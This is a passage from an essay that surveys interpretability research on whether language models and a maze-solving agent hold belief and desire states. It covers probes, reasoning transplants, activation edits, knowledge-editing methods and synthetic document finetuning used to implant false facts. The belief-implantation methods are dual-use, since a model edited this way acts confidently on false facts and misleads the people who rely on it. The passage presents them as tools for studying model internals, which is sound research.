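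Okcu and colleagues began with a fuller notion of belief, a probability q(s) for each possible state s of a game. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, play on a 9 × 9 text grid with a key, a locked door and a goal. At each step the model saw the whole grid, wrote some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. The researchers collected 3,194 of these decisions and fitted probes to the model's activations to predict the agent's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Together the probes give q(s).

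To stand in for desire, the researchers fitted a value function g, which assigns a number to each state, so that the model's actual moves tended to lead to states with high values. If T(s, a) is the state that follows from taking action a in state s, the belief-action gap of the chosen action a is

R = maxₐ′ Σ q(s) · g(T(s, a′)) − Σ q(s) · g(T(s, a))

with both sums over all states. The first term is the expected value of the best action given the decoded belief, and the second is that of the action the model took. This is the Bayesian picture of choice that Lewis thought folk psychology resembles, used as a measuring instrument.

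Here is a small example with invented numbers. The probes give a 0.7 probability that the agent is in cell 1 and 0.3 that it is in cell 2. From cell 1, moving up leads to a state worth 4 and moving right to one worth 1. From cell 2, moving up leads to a state worth 1 and moving right to one worth 5. The expected values are

up: 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1
right: 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2

If the model moves right, the gap is 0.9. The value of perfect information is a separate quantity that measures how much the agent would gain by learning its position before moving. An agent that knew its position would go up from cell 1 and right from cell 2, for an expected value of 4.3, so the gain is 4.3 − 3.1 = 1.2.

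Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with those it made when forced to answer at once. With reasoning, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. But the probes' accuracy at identifying the agent's exact cell in unfamiliar states also fell, from 34.8 percent to 13.1 percent, compared with 2.6 percent for guessing. The value of perfect information rose from 0.214 to 0.314. The researchers conclude that reasoning made the moves fit the decoded belief better without making that belief more precise.

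However, a less certain belief can shrink the gap by itself. If the values and the move to the right in the example stay the same, and only the probabilities change from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.6 and 0.4, moving up is worth 2.8 and moving right 2.6. The gap drops from 0.9 to 0.2, and the value of perfect information rises from 1.2 to 1.6. This matches the pattern in the experiment, even though the agent did nothing differently.

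The values raise a second difficulty. Okcu and colleagues fitted one value function to the moves made without reasoning and another to those made after it. In new states, these functions predicted 29.2 and 45.2 percent of moves respectively, while random guessing among the four possible moves would predict 25 percent. An error in the fitted values looks the same as a failure to act on belief. Similarly, a man who expects rain but leaves his umbrella at home may be failing to act on his belief, or he may like getting wet. A better comparison would score both sets of moves against the same beliefs and the same values.

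Some evidence for a real gap does not depend on these estimates. In three cases, the agent walked into a wall, but when the researchers asked the model about it separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked. This is only three cases, and the separate question may have prompted the model to work out something it had not worked out when it moved.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

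Okcu and colleagues then combined the prompt from one decision with the opening part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. When they forced an answer at that point, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of about 0.60 to 0.67, and the move that belonged to the prompt about 0.13 to 0.17. They also tried adding one sentence saying that, after another look at the grid, the model's second choice was correct. The model switched to that move every time when its confidence in the move it eventually made was below 0.7, and 62.5 percent of the time when that confidence was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the move 9.6 percent of the time.

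In the second, they edited the activations at up to twelve of the last tokens before the answer, where a probe could read how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6 percent of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same length. Swapping only a small subspace of the activations never produced the intended move, while swapping all the activations at those tokens produced it in 20.8 percent of cases. The researchers say these results do not show that the model ignores the information there.

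The timing of the edits may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a state while the model was still reasoning, so the injection may have changed the rest of the reasoning text, which then changed the answer. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations after the model had written its reasoning, so later computations could still draw on that text. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating the first study's injections while keeping the original reasoning fixed word for word.

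The studies also used different standards of success. One counts a slight shift between two answers, while the other requires a particular move out of four. They also involve different kinds of information. The model stored facts about capital cities in its weights during training, but the agent's position changes, so the model has to read it off the grid at each step.

The shape of the representation might matter too. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that models represent their estimates of a distribution's mean and spread on smooth, curved surfaces in activation space. Moving activations in a straight line can push them off such a surface, so an edit might fail even if the model uses the state. It is an open question whether representations of grid positions have a similar geometry.

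### Written reasoning as the occupant

The transplants suggest that the written reasoning could be the state that plays the role of belief. The prompt determines what the model writes, each sentence influences the next, and replacing the text changes the move. About two thirds of the sentences written before the model settled on a move describe or reconstruct the grid, so a transplanted opening probably contains a false account of where the agent is. A model that reads that account and acts on it is behaving as if it believed it.

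Lewis was looking for an inner state. The text is outside the network's activations, but it is part of the larger system made up of the network and the program that feeds the network's output back into it.

One objection is that the model seems to decide before it writes the decision down. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at many points and forced an answer each time. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the model eventually wrote the move as a conclusion, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. The sentence that announces the decision therefore rarely produces it, though earlier sentences may.

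A deeper problem is that a model's written reasoning includes statements the model doesn't accept, such as possibilities it considers and rejects, claims it attributes to the user, and mistakes it later corrects. The content of a sentence is clear, but whether the model holds it true depends on how the network processes it. So answering the second question about belief, what marks a proposition as accepted, requires going back to the activations.

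The one-sentence edit does not test belief very well either, because it recommends a move without saying anything new about the grid. A better test would change a premise in the reasoning, for example by changing the agent's stated position from row 3 to row 5, and then let the model continue. If the text plays the role of belief, later sentences should follow from the agent being in row 5, and the move should suit that position. If the model instead rereads the grid in the prompt and corrects the mistake, the written sentence is closer to a note that the model checks against better evidence.

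### Answers that do not reach the output

Other work looks at models whose activations contain the right answer while their output is wrong. In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) gave models short stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about what causes what. Across eight models, a linear probe recovered the answer supported by the story with at least 96.9 percent accuracy, while the models' own answers were right between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time.

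Removing the probe's direction from Qwen2.5-7B nearly erased the difference between its predictions for paired prompts with cause and effect swapped, but pushing the activations along that direction did not reliably change the model's answers. Replacing the whole final-token state at layer 27 with the state from a matching story that agrees with common sense corrected 57 percent of the 42 wrong answers.

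The same model's accuracy rose from 0.263 on the ordinary yes-or-no question to 0.988 when it chose between two labelled options, one for each direction of causation. If one state supports both answers, it guides one kind of output and not the other. A scattered set of mechanisms would also produce this pattern. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their probe's labels partly coincide with the question's format, and that a probe fitted to one wording transfers poorly to others.

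A simpler fault can look much the same. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model said yes to all of them. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, and the difference between the model's "yes" and "no" logits separated them almost as well, at 0.89. That difference was usually larger for valid conclusions, but it favored "yes" for every conclusion. Shifting the decision threshold by a single number, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

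On this account, much of what researchers describe as hidden knowledge has already reached the output, where a bias outweighs it. The bias belongs to the decision step, so it is little evidence against the state that feeds that step. Bias does not explain every case, since recalibrating the yes-or-no probabilities did little to fix Ding and Zhang's failures. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, describe a related failure in which the right answer is decodable partway through the network but another answer scores higher at the end. Raising the right answer's support to the level typical of successful answers fixed most failures in most of the models they studied.

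The size of such gaps can mislead. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) reports that in 32.0 percent of samples a probe judged a proposed answer correctly and the model judged it wrongly. On average, the probe was right 66 percent of the time and the model 50 percent. If their judgments were independent, we would expect only the probe to be right in 0.66 × 0.50, or 33 percent, of samples. The evidence that the model encodes more information than its answers reflect is therefore the 16-point difference in accuracy, and the 32 percent adds nothing to it.

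### One edit, from evidence to choice

No published study appears to have changed one state in a model and then tested how that state responds to evidence, what else the model concludes from it and how the model then acts. The closest study is *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026). In each of five rounds, a model recommends one of three flights to a user. The user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price, and shows the model the preferred flight after each round. An ideal assistant would update its beliefs about these preferences by Bayes' rule and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

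The researchers compared two versions of Gemma-2 9B. Earlier work had trained one on the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its reasonable mistakes, and the other on the user's actual choices. The first version matched the ideal assistant in 84 percent of cases, and the second did so in 69 percent. Probes decoded beliefs about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both versions, more accurately in the first.

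They then built an average state for each preference, such as a strong liking for low prices, and blended it into the activations after the fourth round. They measured how often the next recommendation changed when the new belief should have changed it and how often it stayed the same when it should have, then averaged the two rates. The first version scored 0.77 and the second 0.52, close to the 0.5 that a model unaffected by the edit would score. A random vector had almost no effect.

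Here one state responds to the evidence and guides a choice. The second version shows that a model can encode much the same belief without using it. When the researchers calculated the best flight from the belief they had decoded from that version, their choice matched the ideal assistant's 78 percent of the time, 9 percentage points more often than the model's own choice did. For the first version the same calculation gained only 2 points, so that version was already using nearly all the information the probes could find.

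The edit had to cover 33 token positions and eight layers, since changing a single position in a single layer did nothing. This makes the failure of Okcu and colleagues' narrower edits less surprising. It is compatible with a common occupant, which can be spread out, but also with a bundle of separate states that happen to change together. Because the training aimed directly at this one task, the result shows that such a state can exist in a language model but doesn't show that ordinary models form one.

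The flight experiment did not test whether the edited belief changes the model's other inferences about the user. After the edit, a researcher could ask whether the user would pay extra for a direct flight, or which hotel they would like, and check whether those answers change too. The experiment also did not vary the model's aim, which was always to please the user. If the researcher asked for the flight the user would like least, the same edited belief should push the recommendation the opposite way.

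## Editing a stored fact and checking what follows from it

The flight experiment changed a belief that the model had formed while reading one conversation. Researchers can also change a model's standing knowledge, such as the location of a famous building, which is stored in its weights. Knowledge-editing methods make a trained model give a new answer to a factual question without retraining it from scratch. Their developers mostly want to correct errors and outdated facts, but the methods can also test whether a state plays the inferential role of a belief. If a state in the model is the belief that the Space Needle is in Seattle, changing it to "Paris" should also change what the model concludes from it, such as which country the tower is in and whether visitors to Seattle can see it. The change should not affect unrelated beliefs, such as where Seattle's football stadium is.

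### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treat a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is located in" and "Seattle". They look for the place where the model recalls the object with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

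1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle" before the first layer, so "Seattle" becomes much less probable.
3. In the restoration run, they add the same noise but reset one activation state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value.

The indirect effect of that state is

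P("Seattle" with noise and the state restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single state at layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token the feed-forward parts had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for the attention heads. They concluded that feed-forward parts in the middle layers take in a subject and output its stored properties, which attention heads later copy to the end of the prompt.

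Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, tests this by rewriting one of those feed-forward parts. It treats the part's output matrix W as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key for the Space Needle, k*, is the average activation at the last token of its name over short random texts that end with the name. The program then searches for a value v* that makes the model say "Paris" when the layer puts it out, without much changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

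W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

where C records how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output moves by the same difference, v* − Wk*, times

(k*ᵀC⁻¹k) ÷ (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

If this fraction is 0.02 for another tower, the edit moves that tower's value only 2 percent as far.

### One edited fact, four kinds of question

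The edit holds up well when the question is reworded. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, Meng and colleagues found that the new answer was more probable than the old one for 99.1 percent of paraphrases. The edit had little effect on other subjects that share the original answer, such as other Seattle buildings. The true answer was more probable than the new one for 78.9 percent of prompts about such subjects, compared with 83.0 percent before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did almost as well on paraphrases (96.6 percent) but fell to 10.3 percent on prompts about the other subjects. The edits also affected freely written text. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model's text credited him with the first vaccine.

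Meng and colleagues report that the model stores a fact separately from its reverse, so changing both "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" takes two edits. People can also find a fact easier to recall in one direction, but someone who came to believe that the Space Needle is in Paris would, on reflection, stop naming it as Seattle's landmark. The editing method is likely to miss the reversed fact because its key is the subject's name, which the reversed prompt doesn't contain.

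Two-step questions pose a similar problem. To answer "What language do people speak around the Space Needle?", the edited model has to retrieve "Paris" and then the language spoken there. An edit that only makes the word "Paris" more probable at the end of the prompt would not help with the second step.

Word order means that an edit can also damage other facts about the same subject. A model reads from left to right, so in "The Space Needle is located in" it processes the name before the words that specify the property. The edited layer therefore produces much the same output when the sentence is about the tower's height or architect. Tests on neighbouring subjects can't detect any such damage.

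### Benchmarks for the consequences

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built the RippleEdits benchmark from several thousand edits to facts taken from Wikidata, a public database. They counted only edits that the model had absorbed and only test questions that it had answered correctly beforehand. In one example, the edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The table shows the accuracy of three editing methods, ROME, MEMIT and MEND, on four of the six tests. The results are for GPT-2 XL, averaged over the benchmark's three sets of facts. MEMIT spreads ROME's change over several layers, and MEND trains a second network to propose the weight changes.

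| What the test asks | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that follow by a logical rule | Whether Prince is now Carminowe's sibling | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| A second step from the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| A first step that leads to the subject | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
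| Other facts about the subject, which should stay the same | Prince's mother | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

The last row is the most damaging because the model knew these facts before the edit. After a ROME edit, it got nearly two thirds of them wrong, which fits the concern that the key identifies only the subject. But the edits carried over to other names for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, at least 86.8 percent of the time in every setting.

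Popular subjects lowered scores most on questions that test logical rules. In GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 percent on these questions when the facts came from a random sample, but 5.5 percent when the subjects were popular. One possible explanation is that the consequences of a famous fact appear many times in the training data, so the model stores them separately instead of deriving them from the fact.

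Cohen and colleagues also tried putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", instead of editing the weights. On average this beat ROME by more than 10 points in GPT-NeoX and by 29 in LLaMA. The models could draw many of the right conclusions when the fact was in the text, so the failures after weight editing are not simply failures of reasoning. But "Imagine that" introduces a supposition, and people can work out what follows from a supposition without believing it.

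*MQuAKE* tests longer chains. In the example that Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *MQuAKE*, give, an edit changes the British prime minister from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak, and the question is who is married to the British prime minister. The questions take two to four steps, and the model gets credit if it answers any of three wordings correctly. The results for GPT-J on invented facts were:

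| | Recalls every single fact in the chain | Answers the multi-step question | Answers it after writing out its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 100% | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| MEND | 60.4% | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| ROME | 84.6% | 7.4% | 19.9% |
| MEMIT | 91.3% | 7.0% | 11.8% |

The unedited model had all the facts but answered fewer than half the questions correctly, so it often fails to combine even facts it learned in training. After editing with ROME, the model's success rate was 7.4 percent, or 18 percent of the unedited model's 40.5 percent. The unedited rate may overstate the model's ability to infer, because some of the original answers probably appeared whole in the training text.

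Written reasoning raised ROME's share to about half. The formula for the edit suggests that this is because the edited layer responds when the subject's name appears in the text. A question about the British prime minister doesn't contain the words "United Kingdom", but if the model writes "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is" as it reasons, the edit takes effect.

Zhong and colleagues then built a system called MeLLo that keeps the edited facts in a list outside the network. The model splits the question into steps and answers each one. MeLLo retrieves the most relevant fact from the list for each step, and the model can then correct its answer. With GPT-J, MeLLo scored 38.9 percent on the invented facts. On real changes from 2021 to 2023 it scored 85.9 percent, compared with 38.2 percent for the best method that changes the weights. Like Cohen and colleagues' prompt, MeLLo puts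 the new fact in the model's input.

The models in these two studies are several generations old, and larger models handled ripple effects better in Cohen and colleagues' tests, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current systems.

### Where tracing points and where editing works

Meng and colleagues treated ROME's success as evidence that the model stores facts where the tracing had located them. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this claim one fact at a time. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each one, and applied ROME separately at nine of the model's 28 layers. Their rewrite score is the rise in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

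If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing results and the rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8 percent. When the researchers repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

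ROME's scores averaged above 96 percent at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little room for a correlation. Much of the variation probably comes from that last layer. But the high scores weaken Meng and colleagues' argument. An edit at layer 6 succeeds even for facts that tracing places in layers 16 to 20, so a successful edit is not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, and summarise this as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

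Overriding a belief is different from changing it. An edited layer may control the answer to "Where is the Space Needle?" while the computations behind other answers still draw on the old information. Asking only that question would then make it look as if the belief had changed.

### Training on documents that assert the fact

Another method, synthetic document finetuning, changes what a model has stored through further training, without researchers choosing which weights to edit. They generate thousands of documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if a false claim were true, and train the model on them. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared this method with prompting and with AlphaEdit, a newer method related to ROME. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents for each and the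 same number of ordinary web pages. The facts ranged from plausible news to obvious falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

Researchers tested how far an implanted fact spread by asking the model to do tasks that depend on it. For example, they asked a model taught that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. The model trained on documents and the prompted model both used the false facts in most of these tasks, except when the facts were obviously false. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one aspect of a fact and leaving the rest.

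Only the document-trained model usually defended its beliefs under pressure. The researchers told it that its training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles, and they had a second model argue against it over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim. Extra reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference. Beliefs in obvious falsehoods were easier to dislodge. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. The state behind its calculations evidently did not control its criticism, as the scattered-roles hypothesis predicts.

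Probe results were similarly mixed. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained a probe to tell the false facts from the true ones, testing it each time on a subject left out of its training. This probe caught most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Its success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the facts it caught, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words that express surprise, and the probe may have picked up traces of that.

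These results may not show that the model infers consequences from the stored fact, because the training documents come from a long description of a world in which the claim is true, and that description includes some of the claim's implications. Training could therefore have stored the fact and its consequences separately. This would fit Slocum and colleagues' finding that the diversity of the documents was a key reason the effects of training spread so widely. However, the coding tasks looked nothing like the documents, and belief in the inverse cube law changed the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find exoplanets.

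A follow-up largely removes this problem. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of false facts. A tag in the prompt stated the relevant fact before each document. They then used the tag to state new false facts, about which the model had seen no documents. Their belief rate is the share of answers that follow the fact without citing the prompt as the source. On simple questions it was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

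For most kinds of fact, the model drew indirect consequences and made estimates from the new facts nearly as often as models trained on documents about each one. It can't have memorised these consequences from such documents, so it had to work them out from one sentence and what it already knew. When challenged in conversation, it believed the new facts less strongly than the separately trained models did. Sutradhar and Roger also translated activations in the middle layers into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these terms appeared much more often for false facts than for true ones, but in the new model they did not. This suggests that the new model wasn't internally marking the claims as false, although that doesn't show that it believed them.

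Their measure is stricter than the ordinary notion of belief in one respect. A person who says "I read in the paper that the bridge is closed" believes it, but the researchers would count that answer as a failure because it names a source. They did this because "the provided facts state" often means that a model is following an instruction. In a later stage they rewarded the model for not naming the source, and they warn that this makes the measure harder to trust.

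The same study found that training on documents can damage beliefs it isn't meant to change. The separately trained models became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up river, while the single model kept most of this ability.

### Two readings of the failed consequences

On one reading, the consequences of an edit fail to follow because no single state is the belief. The model would have one mechanism for completing "The Space Needle is in", another for naming Seattle's landmarks, and others for questions answered in its training text. It would then lack the functionally discrete beliefs that common sense assumes. The separate storage of reversed facts supports this reading, and so does the gravity model.

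The other reading is that the model does have such a state, but the edit missed it. Hase and colleagues' finding supports this reading, as do the better results from prompts and documents. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) examines part of this reading by separating two-step questions that use the edited fact in the first step from those that use it in the second, and by repeating ROME's edit in several layers.

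The errors in RippleEdits don't fit either reading well. If the consequences were stored separately, or if the edit had left the real belief untouched, the model should usually have kept giving the old answer. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures from each of several combinations of model and method. After ROME edits, LLaMA gave the old answer in only 20.5 percent of its failures, declined to answer in 45 percent, and gave some other wrong answer in the rest. The edit had therefore changed the answers to most of these questions, but by disturbing the subject's representation instead of updating it. This counts against ROME as a test, because a clumsy change to a belief and a change to something other than a belief can produce the same errors.

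*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) measures the similarity between two facts' gradients, which indicates how far the same weight changes would make both facts more probable, and relates it to how well an edit to one fact carries over to the other. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses chains of logical rules to try to improve this spread, reports that logical consequences are the hardest category. If edits spread only between facts that share weights, the spread would depend on how the facts are stored and not on inference, whereas a belief should affect whatever follows from it, regardless of where the model stores the related facts.

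Document training would allow a more decisive test. A researcher could replace part of the cake model's activations with the matching part from the original model while the cake model answers the direct question about baking temperature. If one stored state underlies all the answers, a replacement that restores 350°F should also change the oven code and the maintenance estimate. If each answer needs its own replacement, training has installed several separate states that agree with each other.

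### Which consequences should follow

Both readings assume that researchers know what a model with the belief would conclude, but often they don't. If the Space Needle is in Paris, someone may have moved it, or it may always have been there, in which case Seattle's history has to change. Slocum and colleagues raise the same issue with an inverse cube law of gravity, which might change the length of the year or come with some mechanism that preserves it. They wrote the long descriptions partly to settle such questions. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) lists twelve open problems for treating edits as rational belief revision, including that some edits have many unknown consequences.

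An example from *MQuAKE* shows how this can distort a score. One edit makes James Watt the creator of the film *WALL-E*, another moves the University of Glasgow to Beijing, and the question is where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters. The benchmark's correct answer is "Beijing", because Watt worked at Glasgow. But someone who came to believe that a James Watt made *WALL-E* might reasonably conclude that he works at Pixar and answer "Emeryville". That was also the correct answer before the edits, so it counts as a failure. Declining to answer may be sensible too, and it accounted for 71 percent of LLaMA's failures in RippleEdits when the fact was in the prompt.

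The objection does not apply to every failure. If Prince is Carminowe's brother, then Carminowe is Prince's sibling, and gaining a sibling doesn't change who Prince's mother is. Tests of the inferential role should give most weight to consequences like these, which hold under any reasonable way of filling in the details.

For the rest, the Bayesian rule for learning offers a standard. After learning only p, an agent should have

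new credence in q = old credence in (p and q) ÷ old credence in p

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure a model's credence, or strength of belief. Roughly, the credence in p is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether p, divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". Before an edit that inserts p, a researcher could divide the credence in (p and q) by the credence in p, then compare the result with the credence in q after the edit. This works poorly for the most blatant falsehoods, because dividing by a very small credence magnifies errors. If the credence in p is 0.001, an error of 0.0005 in the credence in (p and q) shifts the result by 0.5.

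Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms of coherence apply to every model. They argue that a belief is defective if it is false, whereas the internal states of a model that has only learned to predict text are defective only if they predict the text badly. Since that text contradicts itself, the model doesn't have to be coherent to predict it well. Training that rewards truthful answers may change this. On their view GPT-J, which many of these experiments used, probably has no beliefs to edit, while Llama 3.3 70B Instruct might.

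Lewis's definition doesn't need this premise, because it depends on whether a state typically produces the beliefs that follow from it, not on whether the model ought to have them. A model trained only to predict text could therefore qualify if its states behaved in the right way. The norms still matter to anyone applying the definition, because according to common sense, people draw roughly the conclusions they should.

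## Goal representations in maze and Sokoban agents

The experiments so far mostly looked for beliefs, but Lewis's definition also covers desire. If a state plays the role of desire, changing it while leaving the agent's representation of the world unchanged should make the agent pursue a new goal, using what it already represents about the world. In the causal model of the belief role, this means swapping D, holding B fixed and observing A.

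Some agents pass this test by design. A goal-conditioned policy takes the current situation and the goal as separate inputs, so an experimenter can change the goal while keeping the situation fixed. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) writes such a policy as π(a | s, φ(g)), the probability of action a given the situation s and an encoding φ of the goal g. A desire is harder to find in an agent that has no separate goal input and was trained on only one task. Researchers have looked for one in small networks that play games. These are not language models, but their tasks are simple enough that we can tell what a goal state should do.

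### An agent drawn to cheese and to a corner

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze, and the agent moves one square or stays still. During training the cheese always lay somewhere in the 5 × 5 region at the top right, and reaching it earned a reward.

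When the cheese is not in the top right corner, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the empty corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge at a point they call the decision square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A classifier given only three distances predicted the outcome with 82.4 percent accuracy, and the agent was more likely to reach the cheese when it was close. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for path length. An agent that only compared routes would ignore straight-line distance, because it can't walk through walls.

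The network has 15 convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every point of an image. Each layer outputs channels, grids of numbers that work like rough maps of the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 × 16 numbers, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked through these channels and found 11 that had high values where the cheese was.

They then replaced these 11 channels with the values from a different maze (an interchange intervention). Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable move at the decision square in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The 40 percent is not a success rate, because the move toward the cheese is often the same for both locations. The 11 percent suggests that the channels carry information besides the cheese's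 location.

The effect is weaker when averaged over every open square of 30 mazes. Move probabilities changed by an average of 1.26 percent when the cheese locations differed and 0.88 percent when they matched, so most of the effect appeared even when the locations matched. Swapping 11 other channels chosen at random changed the probabilities by 0.54 and 0.60 percent, respectively. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result is weaker than they expected, but point out that an average can hide large changes at a few pivotal squares.

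### Moving the target

The researchers tried to retarget the agent by setting a single activation in one of the 11 channels to +5.5, at the position corresponding to a chosen square in the maze. The agent often walked towards that square instead of the real cheese. At other times the edit did not draw the agent to the square, just as real cheese sometimes fails to attract it.

To measure how far this control extended, they removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn. The score for a square that is n steps from the start is

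(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

where each p is the probability of taking the next step on the direct path. On 13 × 13 mazes the average score was 0.647 for the single activation and 0.695 for an edit to all 11 channels. These numbers look higher than they are, because the score describes a typical step and not the whole journey. If a path of ten steps scored exactly 0.695, the agent would follow it without a detour about 2.6 percent of the time, since 0.695¹⁰ ≈ 0.026. It could still arrive after a few wrong turns.

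Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any edit, so the network must have other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the researchers did not find. The edits also worked less well the further the target was from the route to the top right corner. They raised the scores at every distance, so they did attract the agent to the target, but they did not remove its attraction to the corner.

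### Hiding the cheese

Mini and colleagues also computed a "cheese vector", the network's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. When they subtracted this vector in 100 mazes, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. Adding the vector had no effect.

The vector could represent either how strongly the cheese attracts the agent or the presence of cheese at a certain place. Three findings favour the second reading. First, subtracting the vector had the same effect on behaviour as deleting the cheese from the picture in two of the mazes that the researchers show, though not in a third. Second, a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general attraction to cheese should work anywhere. Third, adding the vector had little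 effect. A stronger attraction should have led the agent to the cheese more often, since the unedited agent misses it in more than a quarter of mazes with a decision square. Adding a signal that cheese is present would change little where the network already registers the cheese. But adding the vector may also have had little effect because the network's response to it had reached its limit.

Adding a "top-right vector" made the agent more likely to go to the top-right corner, as a desire to go there would, but subtracting it did not make the agent less likely to go there. The researchers suggest that the network tracks how much priority to give the corner. But they computed the vector by comparing the maze with a version that had an open path reaching higher up in the corner, so it may represent only that such a path exists.

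### A location and a habit

The simplest alternative to a desire for cheese is a record of where the cheese is, combined with a fixed tendency, stored in the weights, to move there. Retargeting can't distinguish the two, because the agent goes to the new location either way. If the state is a belief about where the cheese is, moving it changes where the agent thinks the cheese is and leaves its desire the same. If the state is the goal of reaching a certain place, moving it gives the agent a new destination.

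The causes of the cheese channels' activity suggest that it is a belief. The picture of the maze determines this activity afresh at every step, as the evidential role requires. If the researchers stopped editing the channels, they would again represent the cheese's actual location. A desire for cheese should be able to persist when no cheese is in sight, and its content should not change each time someone moves the cheese. The cheese channels do not count as a desire by the test at the start of this section, because editing them changes the agent's representation of the world.

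*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes describing the syntactic properties of goal representations separately from their semantic ones. On a natural reading, this separates the form of a representation from what it is about. Each cheese channel is clearly a grid with a peak, but there is a dispute about whether the peak means "the cheese is here" or "go here".

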